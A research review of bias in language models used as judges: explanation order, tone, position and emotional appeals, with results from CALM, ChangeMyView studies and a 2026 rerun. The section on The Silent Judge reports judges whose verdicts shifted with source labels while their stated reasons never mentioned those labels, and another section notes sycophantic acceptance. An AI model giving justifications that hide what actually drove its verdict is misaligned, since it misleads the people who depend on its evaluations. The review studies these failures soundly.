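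| Model | RewardBench, reasons first | RewardBench, verdict only | MT-Bench, reasons first | MT-Bench, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

Explaining first helped all three small models. Prometheus, a model built specifically for judging, was useless without explaining first. GPT-4o did slightly better without an explanation on one collection and slightly worse on the other. When the models scored the answers instead of choosing between them, explaining lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons.

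Asking for an explanation can make verdicts worse because it removes uncertainty. A model gives each possible verdict a probability, and the figures in the table average these probabilities over both orders of the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 55% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 10% when it comes second. The average is 32.5%, so B wins. If the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, it may become almost certain each time, giving A nearly 100% in one order and nearly 0% in the other. The average is then about 50%, which no longer shows that the judge leaned more strongly towards B. Wang and colleagues found that explanations narrowed the spread of probabilities and made severe position bias more common.

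*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports more benefit from explanations. Its judges normally explained before deciding, and most became less consistent when told to give only a verdict. On hard comparisons, this change made Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while the stronger DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved. This result doesn't conflict with the lower accuracy that Wang and colleagues sometimes found, because consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as the moral-judgement training in the previous section showed.

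Asking for the explanation after the verdict seems to matter less. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected conversations written by professional script writers and had people compare a model's next line with the writer's own. An LLM judge made the same comparison, with or without being asked to explain its verdict afterwards.

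The correlation between the judge's yes-or-no answers and human ratings of content fell from 0.40 to 0.23 when the prompt called for an explanation. The drop can't be attributed to explaining alone, because the question changed too. The judge's task went from deciding whether the two lines contained the same information to deciding whether a line seemed natural and written by a human, which the human ratings didn't measure.

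The prompts for scores from 1 to 5 were more alike. For content, the correlation was 0.26 without an explanation and 0.28 with one, and for style it was 0.24 without and 0.20 with. One would expect differences this small if the judge gives its score before its reasons. They could also come from the wording, because only the prompt that didn't ask for an explanation defined the ends of the scale.

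Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested step-by-step reasoning as part of CALM, a benchmark for twelve possible biases in LLM judges. They report that the reasoning made most of the six models more accurate, with gains ranging from 0.7 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo to 7 for GLM-4.

With the ordinary CALM prompt, the model already has to give a short explanation before its verdict, so this comparison is not between explaining and not explaining. The step-by-step prompt adds an instruction to solve the user's question independently first and then compare both answers with that solution. It also drops criteria such as creativity and level of detail, leaving only correctness and helpfulness. Either change could have raised accuracy.

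The smallest gain, 0.7 points, may also be chance. The paper describes the data for this test in two ways, but with either 439 or 500 pairs, the gain amounts to only three or four pairs. When Ye and colleagues repeated a prompt on the 439-pair set, GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict in 14% of cases.

Solving the question first makes sense for arithmetic, where the judge can check each answer against its own. When the judge compares two speeches on pet theft, there is no problem to solve first. It could write its own speech, but that wouldn't be a correct answer to check the others against, and it might then pick whichever speech was more like its own. The gains in CALM are therefore weak evidence that reasoning would improve judgements of convincingness.

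### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation could still be useful without improving the verdict, if it told the reader what the verdict was based on. Researchers can test this by changing something that should not matter, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used 100 pairs of explanations from an online question forum and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a sentence about its origin, for instance that a human expert had written it, or that it dated from 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The models judged each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the texts in the same order. The table gives some of the results.

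| Texts | Judge | Labels compared | First text chosen with the first label | First text chosen with the second label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | GPT-4o | 2025, 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025, 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Explanations | GPT-4o | Expert, unknown source | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
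| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human, language model | 83% | 61% | 22 points |

Swapping the dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on the explanations. The number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these figures. The settings removed most of the randomness from the answers, so random variation probably doesn't explain the changes. Yet neither model mentioned a label in any of its justifications, under any condition. The models cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

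*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this pattern rationalization bias, meaning that a judge systematically gives plausible reasons that did not cause its decision. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) explains that a judge is unfaithful when labels shift its verdicts and it doesn't acknowledge them. A failure to mention the labels is therefore not enough to establish the bias, since the labels may not have affected the verdicts.

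The prompt in *The Silent Judge* made the models less likely to mention what had influenced their verdicts. It told them to consider correctness and clarity, and asked why the chosen response was better, not what had led them to choose it. "It is clearer" is a fair answer to that question, and may be true of the chosen text. The models also gave their verdict before their reason, so they had to defend a choice they had already made. Reasoning first might not have helped much, though. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models followed a hint to an answer and then left the hint out of their step-by-step reasoning.

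A model's explanation that emotion played no part in its comparison of two arguments may therefore be wrong. The model generates that explanation to fit the prompt and the verdict, and may have no reliable access to what produced the verdict. Rewriting the arguments, as Chen and Eger did, is a better test of whether emotion mattered than asking the model.

None of this proves that models leave the influence of emotion out of their explanations. The labels in *The Silent Judge* were separate sentences about a text, while emotion is part of the text, so it is natural to mention when judging the text, and models sometimes do. In one example from Ye and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped preferring an answer after it was rewritten to sound angry, and gave the "confrontational tone" as a reason. The same study describes judges that gave fake citations as a reason for their verdicts, but did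 not mention revision when they scored revised answers higher.

Useful explanations would mention emotion more often when the verdict depended on it than when it didn't, so counting mentions overall is not enough. If a model mentions emotion in 40% of the cases where adding it changed the verdict, and also in 40% of the cases where adding it changed nothing, the mentions don't help a reader tell the two kinds of case apart.

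## Emotional replies that changed people's minds, and how models responded to them

Chen and Eger asked readers which of two texts was more convincing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, published by Lin Chen, Yitong Chen and Yong Li in August 2026, instead looks at whether a reply on an internet forum changed the mind of the person it answered. The researchers gave the same replies to eight language models and asked each model whether the reply had changed its view.

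### Finding an argument convincing and changing one's mind

How persuasive people find a message is only loosely related to whether it changes their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, notes that people can rate a message as very persuasive and still keep their own stance. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correction for measurement error. Some of that correlation may come from people rating a message highly because they already agreed with it. The correlation also doesn't show that the better-rated of two messages changes more minds.

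Some techniques look persuasive to onlookers without helping the writer who uses them. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) studied replies that grant an opponent's point before disagreeing with it. Among Yahoo News comments containing words such as "but" and "however", the study's software found concessions in 49% of those that annotators had labelled persuasive and in 33% of the others. On ChangeMyView, a forum where posters award deltas to replies that change their minds, replies that won a delta were no more likely to contain concessions than other replies. The software made many mistakes, but labels by human annotators also gave no sign that concessions helped.

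### Where the replies came from

The August study uses forum discussions from 2013 to 2015 that Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected for *Winning Arguments*. Its researchers kept only deltas that a poster gave to someone's first reply without further discussion, so that each delta could be attributed to a single text. This left 2,262 posts. They paired each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, which made 3,016 pairs, or 6,032 replies. The models judged each reply separately.

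Exactly half of the replies in this sample therefore succeeded. Success is much rarer on the forum itself, where Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, counted 7,254 deltas among 864,890 comments on social and political posts, or less than 1%. If 40% of some type of reply succeeded in the August study, that means the type did worse than the sample's average, not that such replies would persuade four people in ten.

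A delta is good evidence that a reply worked, because it comes from someone who held the opposing view and has to explain what changed. A missing delta is weaker evidence that a reply failed, because the poster may never have read it, or may have changed their mind only after more discussion, which the August study counts as a failure. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. When they compared replies, they used only busy discussions in which the poster was still answering after several failed attempts, and matched the replies by vocabulary. The August study describes no such precautions.

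### What the models had to decide

The eight models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The oldest models date from 2024, and GPT-5.5 dates from 2026.

In the main condition, the prompt identified the model as the original poster and presented the post, then the reply. The model had to award a delta if its original claim "no longer fully represents what you believe", whether through a complete change of view or a "substantial adjustment". This is stricter than the forum's own rule, quoted by Musi and colleagues, that posters should award a delta when their view has changed "in some way". The model gave its verdict before its justification.

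In a second condition, the model played an impartial observer and had to predict whether the reply would change the poster's mind. All eight models answered yes less often in this role. The drop was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Judging from its reported errors, it answered yes to about 80% of replies as the poster and 20% as the observer. The researchers connect the high rate as the poster with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them.

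Other evidence also suggests that models are too easily moved when they play a person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had language models stand in for people in debates. On average, the models' stated beliefs moved further when the other side only repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the case. The percentages below are therefore a poor measure of how persuadable a model is in general. Differences between types of reply within the same condition are more informative.

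### How closely the models matched people

Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o mini, was right 53.9% of the time (kappa 0.079).

The models had similar error rates but made different errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind, but also 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%, respectively.

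Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the posters, with kappa between models ranging from 0.190 to 0.548. The researchers take this as a sign that models share a way of judging that differs from people's. That may be so, but agreement was also easier for the models because they all read the same text under the same instructions. The posters had experiences and doubts that they hadn't written down, and some may not have read the reply.

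There is no human score to compare these with, because only the person who wrote each post could change their mind about it. An older result gives some idea of how hard the task is. Tan and colleagues trained software to pick the successful reply from two similar ones, and it was right about 65% of the time on new discussions, compared with about 60% for always picking the longer reply.

### How the replies got their labels

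GPT-5.1, which was not one of the eight models, judged separately whether each reply contained logos, pathos and ethos (appeals to reason, emotion and credibility). The definitions and examples it used came from *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises* (Hidey, Musi and colleagues, 2017), which defines pathos broadly, to include anything the audience can identify with. One example of pathos is a warning that the spread of antibiotics "will be a threat for the next generation", which some readers would call a reason. Ethos covers personal experience, expertise and citing an authority, such as a Nobel Prize winner.

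The researchers checked GPT-5.1's labels by having a second model, GLM-5.2, relabel all the replies. The two models agreed at a kappa of 0.817. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 replies by hand. Their kappa with each other was 0.660, and GPT-5.1's kappas with them were 0.570 and 0.735, so GPT-5.1 was about as reliable as a person overall.

These figures pool the three labels, however, so we can learn little from them about purely emotional replies. GPT-5.1 found logos in about 97% of replies and pathos without logos or ethos in only 1.0%, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one purely emotional reply. Such a small group is also sensitive to labelling errors. About 1,556 replies were labelled both logos and pathos. If GPT-5.1 had missed the reasoning in 1% of these replies, the purely emotional group would have grown by about 16.

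### Success rates by type of appeal

The study gives percentages and not the number of purely emotional replies, but the number follows from them. One percent of 6,032 is about 60, and

25 / 60 = 41.67%,

which is exactly the reported success rate with people. The same reasoning gives the other numbers in the table. Model rates are averages over the eight models in the role of the poster.

| Appeals in the reply | Number of replies (calculated) | Changed the poster's mind | Accepted by models |
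|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos only | 60 | 41.67% | 24.34% |
| Ethos only | 13 | 30.77% | 29.65% |
| Ethos and pathos | 84 | 42.86% | 49.08% |
| Logos, ethos and pathos | about 917 | 57.08% | 65.93% |

People and models differed most on purely emotional replies. As observers, the models expected only about 5% to 10% of these replies to succeed. They accepted about 50% of replies that used only logical appeals (logos), so they were not rejecting everything.

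Of the 60 replies, 25 changed the poster's mind and the average model accepted about 15, a small gap in absolute terms. With so few replies, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. That range includes the sample's average of 50%, so the data can't show whether purely emotional replies persuade people less often than average.

The researchers conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals, but the figures suggest this only for emotion without any reasoning. About 43% of all replies contained pathos, nearly always together with logos, and replies with all three appeals did best with both models and people. Models accepted these replies even more often than people did, so the mere presence of emotion doesn't explain how models judged the 60 purely emotional replies.

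The researchers also conclude that models give too much weight to credibility, because models accepted every combination of appeals that included ethos more often than people did. Models did not accept ethos alone more often, but only 13 replies used it, too few to show much. For ethos with pathos, the gap is about five replies out of 84. The nine-point gap for all three appeals rests on far more data, but some of it could arise because four of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, accepted more than half of all replies whatever the appeal.

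### What else differed between the replies

These are real replies by people trying to change someone's mind, and a purely emotional reply differs from one with all three appeals in more than its lack of reasoning. It also makes different points and is probably shorter, because a longer text has more room for several kinds of appeal.

Length matters a good deal. The researchers estimated how nine features of the posts and replies were related to success. An odds ratio above 1 means success was more likely when a reply had more of the feature, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

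| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that the post didn't use | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |

Longer replies did better with both people and models, so length could explain some of the success of replies that combine appeals. Length explains the gap between people and models less well, since both judged the same texts and length had a slightly weaker effect on the models. The third row could matter more, because people rewarded replies that brought in something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. If emotional replies often tell a story instead of addressing the poster's points, models might reject them for that reason and not for their emotion.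 The study compares the raw rates for each appeal, which can't separate these explanations.

### Whether emotion changes people's minds in other data

Other studies don't show a consistent benefit from emotion. On the same forum, Hidey and colleagues labelled the reasons people gave in 78 discussions. Reasons that appealed to both logic and emotion made up 23% of the total in successful discussions and 17% in the others. However, Tan and colleagues found that successful replies used calmer words than similar unsuccessful ones. In the August study's random pairs, the emotional intensity of the words wasn't clearly related to success with either people or models.

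In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) had a language model sort replies from the forum by ten strategies. Replies that showed empathy received more deltas, as did replies that made concessions, a strategy Musi and colleagues had defined more narrowly. Emotional appeals made no measurable difference, but that category also included personal attacks and rhetorical questions, and empathy had its own category. GPT-5.1's definition of pathos included empathy, so the two studies could reach different conclusions about "emotion" from the same replies.

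Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, asked people for their position on issues such as the death penalty before and after they read a short forum exchange. Emotional and factual exchanges moved people by similar amounts, but balanced summaries by professionals moved them more than either. The effect also depended on the reader, with conscientious people responding more to emotional exchanges.

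Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with people, who reported their belief after every message. Among 32 participants, the amount of pathos had no clear relation to how far their beliefs moved, but beliefs moved less when messages used more ethos. The same was true of ethos in 750 earlier debates. This fits the idea that models overrate credibility, though here too the messages differed in other ways. The study's evidence on pathos is mixed, because in an analysis of 84 participants, those whose beliefs moved most had tended to receive more emotional messages.

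### Why older models seemed to favour emotion

In Chen and Eger's experiment, ten of eleven models from 2023 and 2024 slightly favoured the more emotional version of an argument. This is compatible with the low rate for purely emotional replies in the August study, although the two results seem opposed.

The main reason is that the studies varied different things. GPT-4o was supposed to add emotion to an argument while keeping its reasons, so the closest comparison in the August study is between replies with logos alone and replies with both logos and pathos. The replies with both also did better with models. A model can rate an argument higher when emotion is added to its reasons, yet rate it lower when emotion replaces them.

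The tasks also differed. Chen and Eger's models had no opinion to defend and chose the better of two texts, so an emotional text could win against a weak rival. In the August study, an emotional reply could succeed only if the model gave up a view that its prompt had just assigned to it.

Another possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote much of the emotional language in Chen and Eger's pairs. Language models may rate another model's emotional prose higher than a forum user's anger or sarcasm.

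Newer models are a less likely explanation for the difference between the studies, because GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B were in both. These two models tended to favour emotional arguments in the first study, but accepted fewer than half of all replies in the second. This doesn't rule out a change in newer models, because the August study gives the rate for purely emotional replies only as an average over all eight models.

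To find out which of these reasons matters, researchers could rewrite the forum replies with more or less emotion and ask the same models both questions. They couldn't use the existing deltas to measure how the rewritten replies affect people, because each delta records one person's response to the original reply. They would need to recruit new participants who hold the view in question and measure their beliefs before and after reading.

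## The same answer in an emotional tone

In a political speech or a forum reply, the emotional passages usually contain some of the reasons too, so it is hard to tell whether a judge is responding to the emotion or the reasons. The two are easier to separate in maths, because a sum comes to $160 whether the answer is worded cheerfully or angrily. Ye and colleagues used maths questions in CALM, their benchmark of biases in LLM judges, to test whether emotional tone changes a verdict. Tone here means the mood of the wording, whether or not it supports a claim.

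### How the test works

In most of CALM's tests, a judge compares two answers to a question, the researchers change one thing that should not matter, and the judge compares them again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. The judge also sees the original prompt a second time, and the consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when it does.

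The questions for the tone test come from two collections of maths problems and one of school science. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote two answers to each. Both had to be correct, complete and about equally long, but one had to be clear and coherent and the other not. One problem asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. The better answer works this out in three plain sentences. The worse one reaches the same result but includes the word "boom" and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude".

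GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, conclusion and length the same. Applying each of the four tones to one answer at a time gives eight versions of each comparison. The judge's prompt lists six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy. It also contains an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but it doesn't mention tone.

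One question is whether the word "laughter" would be on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Both answers are no. The better one explains how dictionaries use alphabetical order, while the worse one compares the word to a friend who turns up late and misses the fun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from 2024, chose the better answer for its clarity and professional tone. The angry version of that answer includes the phrase "not rocket science" and ends with "Get it right!" Claude still called this version more precise, but switched to the other answer because of the angry tone.

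An angry tone changed Claude's verdict, but Claude missed a factual error in the better answer both times. The answer places "laughter" after "litter", although the word comes before "lever".

### The rerun of October 2026

Ye and colleagues tested six models from 2024. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated nine of CALM's twelve tests with two of those models and five from 2026. Each model wrote a short explanation before its verdict and could not declare a tie.

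The rerun of the tone test covers 150 questions, 50 from each collection. CALM's paper lists 500, but its published data contain emotional rewrites for only 150. The data also always put the better answer first, so a judge that simply favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in half of the comparisons.

They also subtracted the changes that happen by chance, which Chen and Eger could not do for their rewritten political arguments. The excess is the share of verdicts that change after the rewriting, minus the share that change when the same prompt is sent again:

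excess = (1 − robustness rate) − (1 − consistency rate) = consistency rate − robustness rate.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 71% of its verdicts when one answer became emotional and, after rounding, 100% when nothing changed. Its excess is

1.00 − 0.71 = 0.29,

or 29 verdicts per 100.

The measure underestimates the effect of tone. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and an emotional tone changes 20. There are only two possible verdicts, so a verdict that changes twice returns to the original. Chance undoes about 2 of the 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 verdicts, which leaves 26 visible changes. Subtracting 10 gives an excess of 16 instead of 20. Most of the judges were so consistent on these questions that the difference hardly matters for the tone test.

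The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for tone and for four other changes. "Claimed majority" means a statement that most people prefer the worse answer, and "padding" means words that add no information.

| Judge | Emotional tone | Answers swapped | Claimed majority | Better answer padded | Fake citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 17 | 37 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
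| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 30 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 29 |

The margin of error for the effect of tone is about three points either way, so all seven judges clearly react to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacts least, but that doesn't make it a better judge. In another test, where GPT-4-Turbo had turned the better answer's reasoning into nonsense, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the damage in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, compared with 2 to 10 for the 2026 models. It may be less sensitive to tone because it is less sensitive in general to how an answer is written.

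### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Position bias almost disappeared in the newer judges, while sensitivity to tone did not weaken. Two older models are weak evidence of a trend, but Ye and colleagues published rates for all six of their models, so the same subtraction can be done for each. For tone, the result is 19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 29 and 34 for the other five, much like the 29 to 38 of the 2026 judges. GPT-4o's result is 30, the same as in the rerun.

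The older figures for position make the improvement look smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo is at 34, but the other five range from 4 to 15, with GPT-4-Turbo already at 4. Much of the drop in the table therefore comes from using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as the older judges.

Swapping the answers can be a problem even when it changes only a few more verdicts than repeating the comparison in the same order. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers were swapped and 9 when the order stayed the same. Most of those changes come from inconsistency rather than a preference for one position, but both are a problem for a person who needs a single reliable verdict.

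Position bias has nearly disappeared in some other recent models, but not in all of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the least position bias in leading and reasoning models and the most in small, cheap ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier version of one of the judges in the table, on news summaries. In 908 comparisons where the order affected its answer, it chose whichever text came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position bias on the same material.

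GPT-3.5 Turbo chose answers more often when they were padded or had a citation, whereas all five models of 2026 chose them less often. Avoiding the citations may be good judgement, since GPT-4-Turbo invented them and some are absurd, such as one in which Nelson Mandela comments in 1994 on a bird leaving its nest.

### Judges mark the emotional answer down

The excess measures how often an emotional tone changes the verdict, but not which answer the change favours. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also report how often each judge picked the better answer when that answer was the emotional one and when the worse answer was.

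| Judge | Both answers as first written | Better answer emotional | Worse answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |

Every judge was less likely to pick the better answer when it was written in an emotional tone, and six of the seven then chose the worse one most of the time. Giving the worse answer an emotional tone changed little, because it was already losing nearly every comparison.

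This asymmetry means that the excess understates how strongly judges react. Half of the comparisons put the tone on the worse answer, which judges almost never picked even when it was calm. A judge that always picked the better answer when both were calm, and never picked an emotional one, would change every verdict in one half of the test and none in the other, so its excess would be only 50. GPT-6.1 Sol's excess of 38 is close to that. Claude Sonnet 5.5's overall excess of 29 corresponds to at least 55 changed verdicts per 100 when the better answer was the emotional one.

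On a benchmark that adds emotional language only to bad answers, a judge that penalizes emotional language would look robust. It might even seem to improve, as GPT-6.1 Sol did when its accuracy rose from 94% to 98%.

### Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful

All four tones made the better answer less likely to win, but cheerfulness had the smallest effect. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the better answer was written in each tone. These figures include chance changes, which were rare on these questions.

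| Tone of the better answer | Five judges of 2026, median | Five judges of 2026, range | GPT-4o in 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 44% | 30–55% | 27% | 20% |
| Sad | 75% | 53–79% | 66% | 34% |
| Angry | 80% | 77–91% | 76% | 36% |
| Fearful | 76% | 59–83% | 65% | 36% |

The two columns for 2024 are not strictly comparable with the rest because they come from Ye and colleagues, who always showed the better answer first.

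Marking an answer down for its tone is easiest to defend when the tone is angry. In one problem, a blue car costs $100, a red car costs 40% less, and the task is to find their total price. The angry answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" before arriving at $160. A judge told to consider helpfulness can reasonably count that rudeness as a fault. But sad and fearful answers lost nearly as often, and they don't have to insult anyone, so rudeness can't be the whole explanation.

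### Whether the rewrites changed more than the tone

Both answers in each pair are supposed to be correct, but they differ in clarity and coherence. An emotional rewrite can easily make the better answer less clear and so remove its only advantage. A judge that then switches is still choosing a correct answer, and is responding to the loss of clarity rather than to the tone. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only rewrites that hold clarity fixed could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

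The padding test is a rough comparison, because it also had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite the better answers to the same kind of question. Redundant sentences also make an answer less clear, but the typical 2026 judge still picked the padded answer 85% of the time, compared with 30% for the emotional one. Most of the effect therefore doesn't come simply from having GPT-4-Turbo rewrite the answer. An angry or fearful rewrite may, however, muddle an explanation far more than padding does.

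Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. On average, eight such models rated the emotional answer 25 percentage points less likely to be better when asked only about accuracy, and 26 points less likely when asked about helpfulness. The rewriting was meant to leave accuracy unchanged, so either a bad general impression affected every criterion, or the rewrites introduced errors.

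Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They define sentiment bias as a difference in judgement caused by emotional tone instead of factual correctness, and criticise CALM for checking only whether a judge's verdict stays the same. A change is an improvement if the original verdict was wrong. This matters little for the tone test because all the judges except GPT-3.5 Turbo initially chose the better answer at least 94% of the time, so very few of their changed verdicts can have been corrections.

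### What the judges have in common

The judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. In Lukassen and colleagues' statistical model of the tone test, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in changed verdicts among the 2026 judges, once differences between the judges were set aside. They suggest that some items may be hard for any language model that acts as a judge, or that some rewrites may have changed more than the tone.

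The 90% is weaker evidence for either explanation than it seems, because the statistical model treats each version of an item as a separate prompt and has no term for which answer is emotional. In half of the prompts, the worse answer is the emotional one, and almost no judge changes its verdict on these. This alone would make judges appear to agree on which prompts change a verdict.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose each judge changes 67% of its verdicts when the better answer is emotional and 2% when the worse one is, and that within each half, judges change verdicts independently of one another. If one judge has changed its verdict on a prompt, the chance that a second judge has done so too is

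(0.67² + 0.02²) / (0.67 + 0.02) = 65%.

If the first judge kept its verdict, the chance for the second is

(0.67 × 0.33 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.33 + 0.98) = 18%.

The actual figures for pairs of 2026 judges were 81% and 10%, so the judges agreed more than the placement of the tone alone would produce. Some of the extra agreement comes from the mildness of cheerful rewrites, and the rest must come from particular questions or rewrites that affect most judges alike.

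Human verdicts on the same items would help explain this agreement, but nobody has collected any. If people also rejected the rewrites that nearly every model rejected, the rewrites would probably be at fault. But if people kept choosing the better answer, the models would share an aversion to emotional wording that people lack. Ye and colleagues suggest that sentiment bias may reflect the human tendency to let feelings guide judgement, but without human verdicts nobody can check whether people would react to these answers as the models did.

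Results for other texts are mixed. After GPT-4o changed the emotion in factual arguments, human readers in Chen and Eger's study turned against the arguments more often than towards them. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one, seem to like a warm tone. In Arena's April 2025 analysis, *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

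The prompts included creative and open-ended requests, a language model labelled the tones, and the cheerful answers may have been better in other ways, so these votes don't show that people would prefer a cheerful solution to a maths problem. Still, the 2026 judges changed nearly half of their verdicts when the better answer became cheerful, which suggests that they don't simply share the taste of chatbot users.

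The wording of the prompt may also matter, since it leaves the judge to decide whether tone is part of a helpful answer. Ye and colleagues recommend adding phrases to the prompt that protect against known biases. When they had two models inspect judging prompts for possible bias, GPT-4-Turbo identified emotional tone in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. An instruction to disregard tone would be easy to test, but it might not work, since the typed decision models still showed position bias after being told to ignore order.

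### Why a sad sum is not an emotional argument

The arithmetic supports the conclusion that a pen costs $1, and would support it equally well without the sad words. The sad tone gives the reader no reason to believe it. The answer has an emotional tone but makes no emotional appeal, because nothing in it is meant to win agreement by making the reader sad.

In the parliamentary speech on stolen pets, the owners' distress is part of the argument. Removing it takes out a premise as well as the emotional tone, so a judge that rates the original above the edited version may be right on logical grounds alone.

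Even there, tone and content can vary independently. "Owners often grieve for months" describes the harm calmly, while a furious speech may never mention it. An experiment closer to CALM's tone test would keep every statement about the owners' distress and change only the wording around it. Chen and Eger's rewrites could change both the statements and the wording.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo marked down emotional answers in CALM, but on average slightly favoured the more emotional side in Chen and Eger's mostly political arguments, so they don't penalise emotion in every text. The difference in task could explain much of the contrast, since the models judged which assistant had answered a question better in CALM and which argument was more convincing in Chen and Eger's study.

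Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to uses where a judge stands in for a human reader's perception, such as rating whether an explanation helps a layperson, because tone and style may properly count there. Judging convincingness is such a use, so the excess of 29 or 38 on maths and science answers can't be used to estimate how often a moving passage would make a political argument lose.

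## Emotional statements and competing advocates in simulated courts

The prompts in the maths experiments left each judge to decide whether tone mattered, but courts have rules about this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Standard Closing Criminal Jury Instructions March 2024* (2024) require jurors to decide only on the evidence and the law, without being influenced by sympathy or fear. The Ninth Circuit's *6.22 Jury Consideration of Punishment*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, also bars jurors from considering punishment when they decide guilt. At sentencing, by contrast, the Sentencing Council's *M3 Remorse* (2019) allows courts in England and Wales to reduce a sentence if the offender is genuinely remorseful, but never to increase one for lack of remorse.

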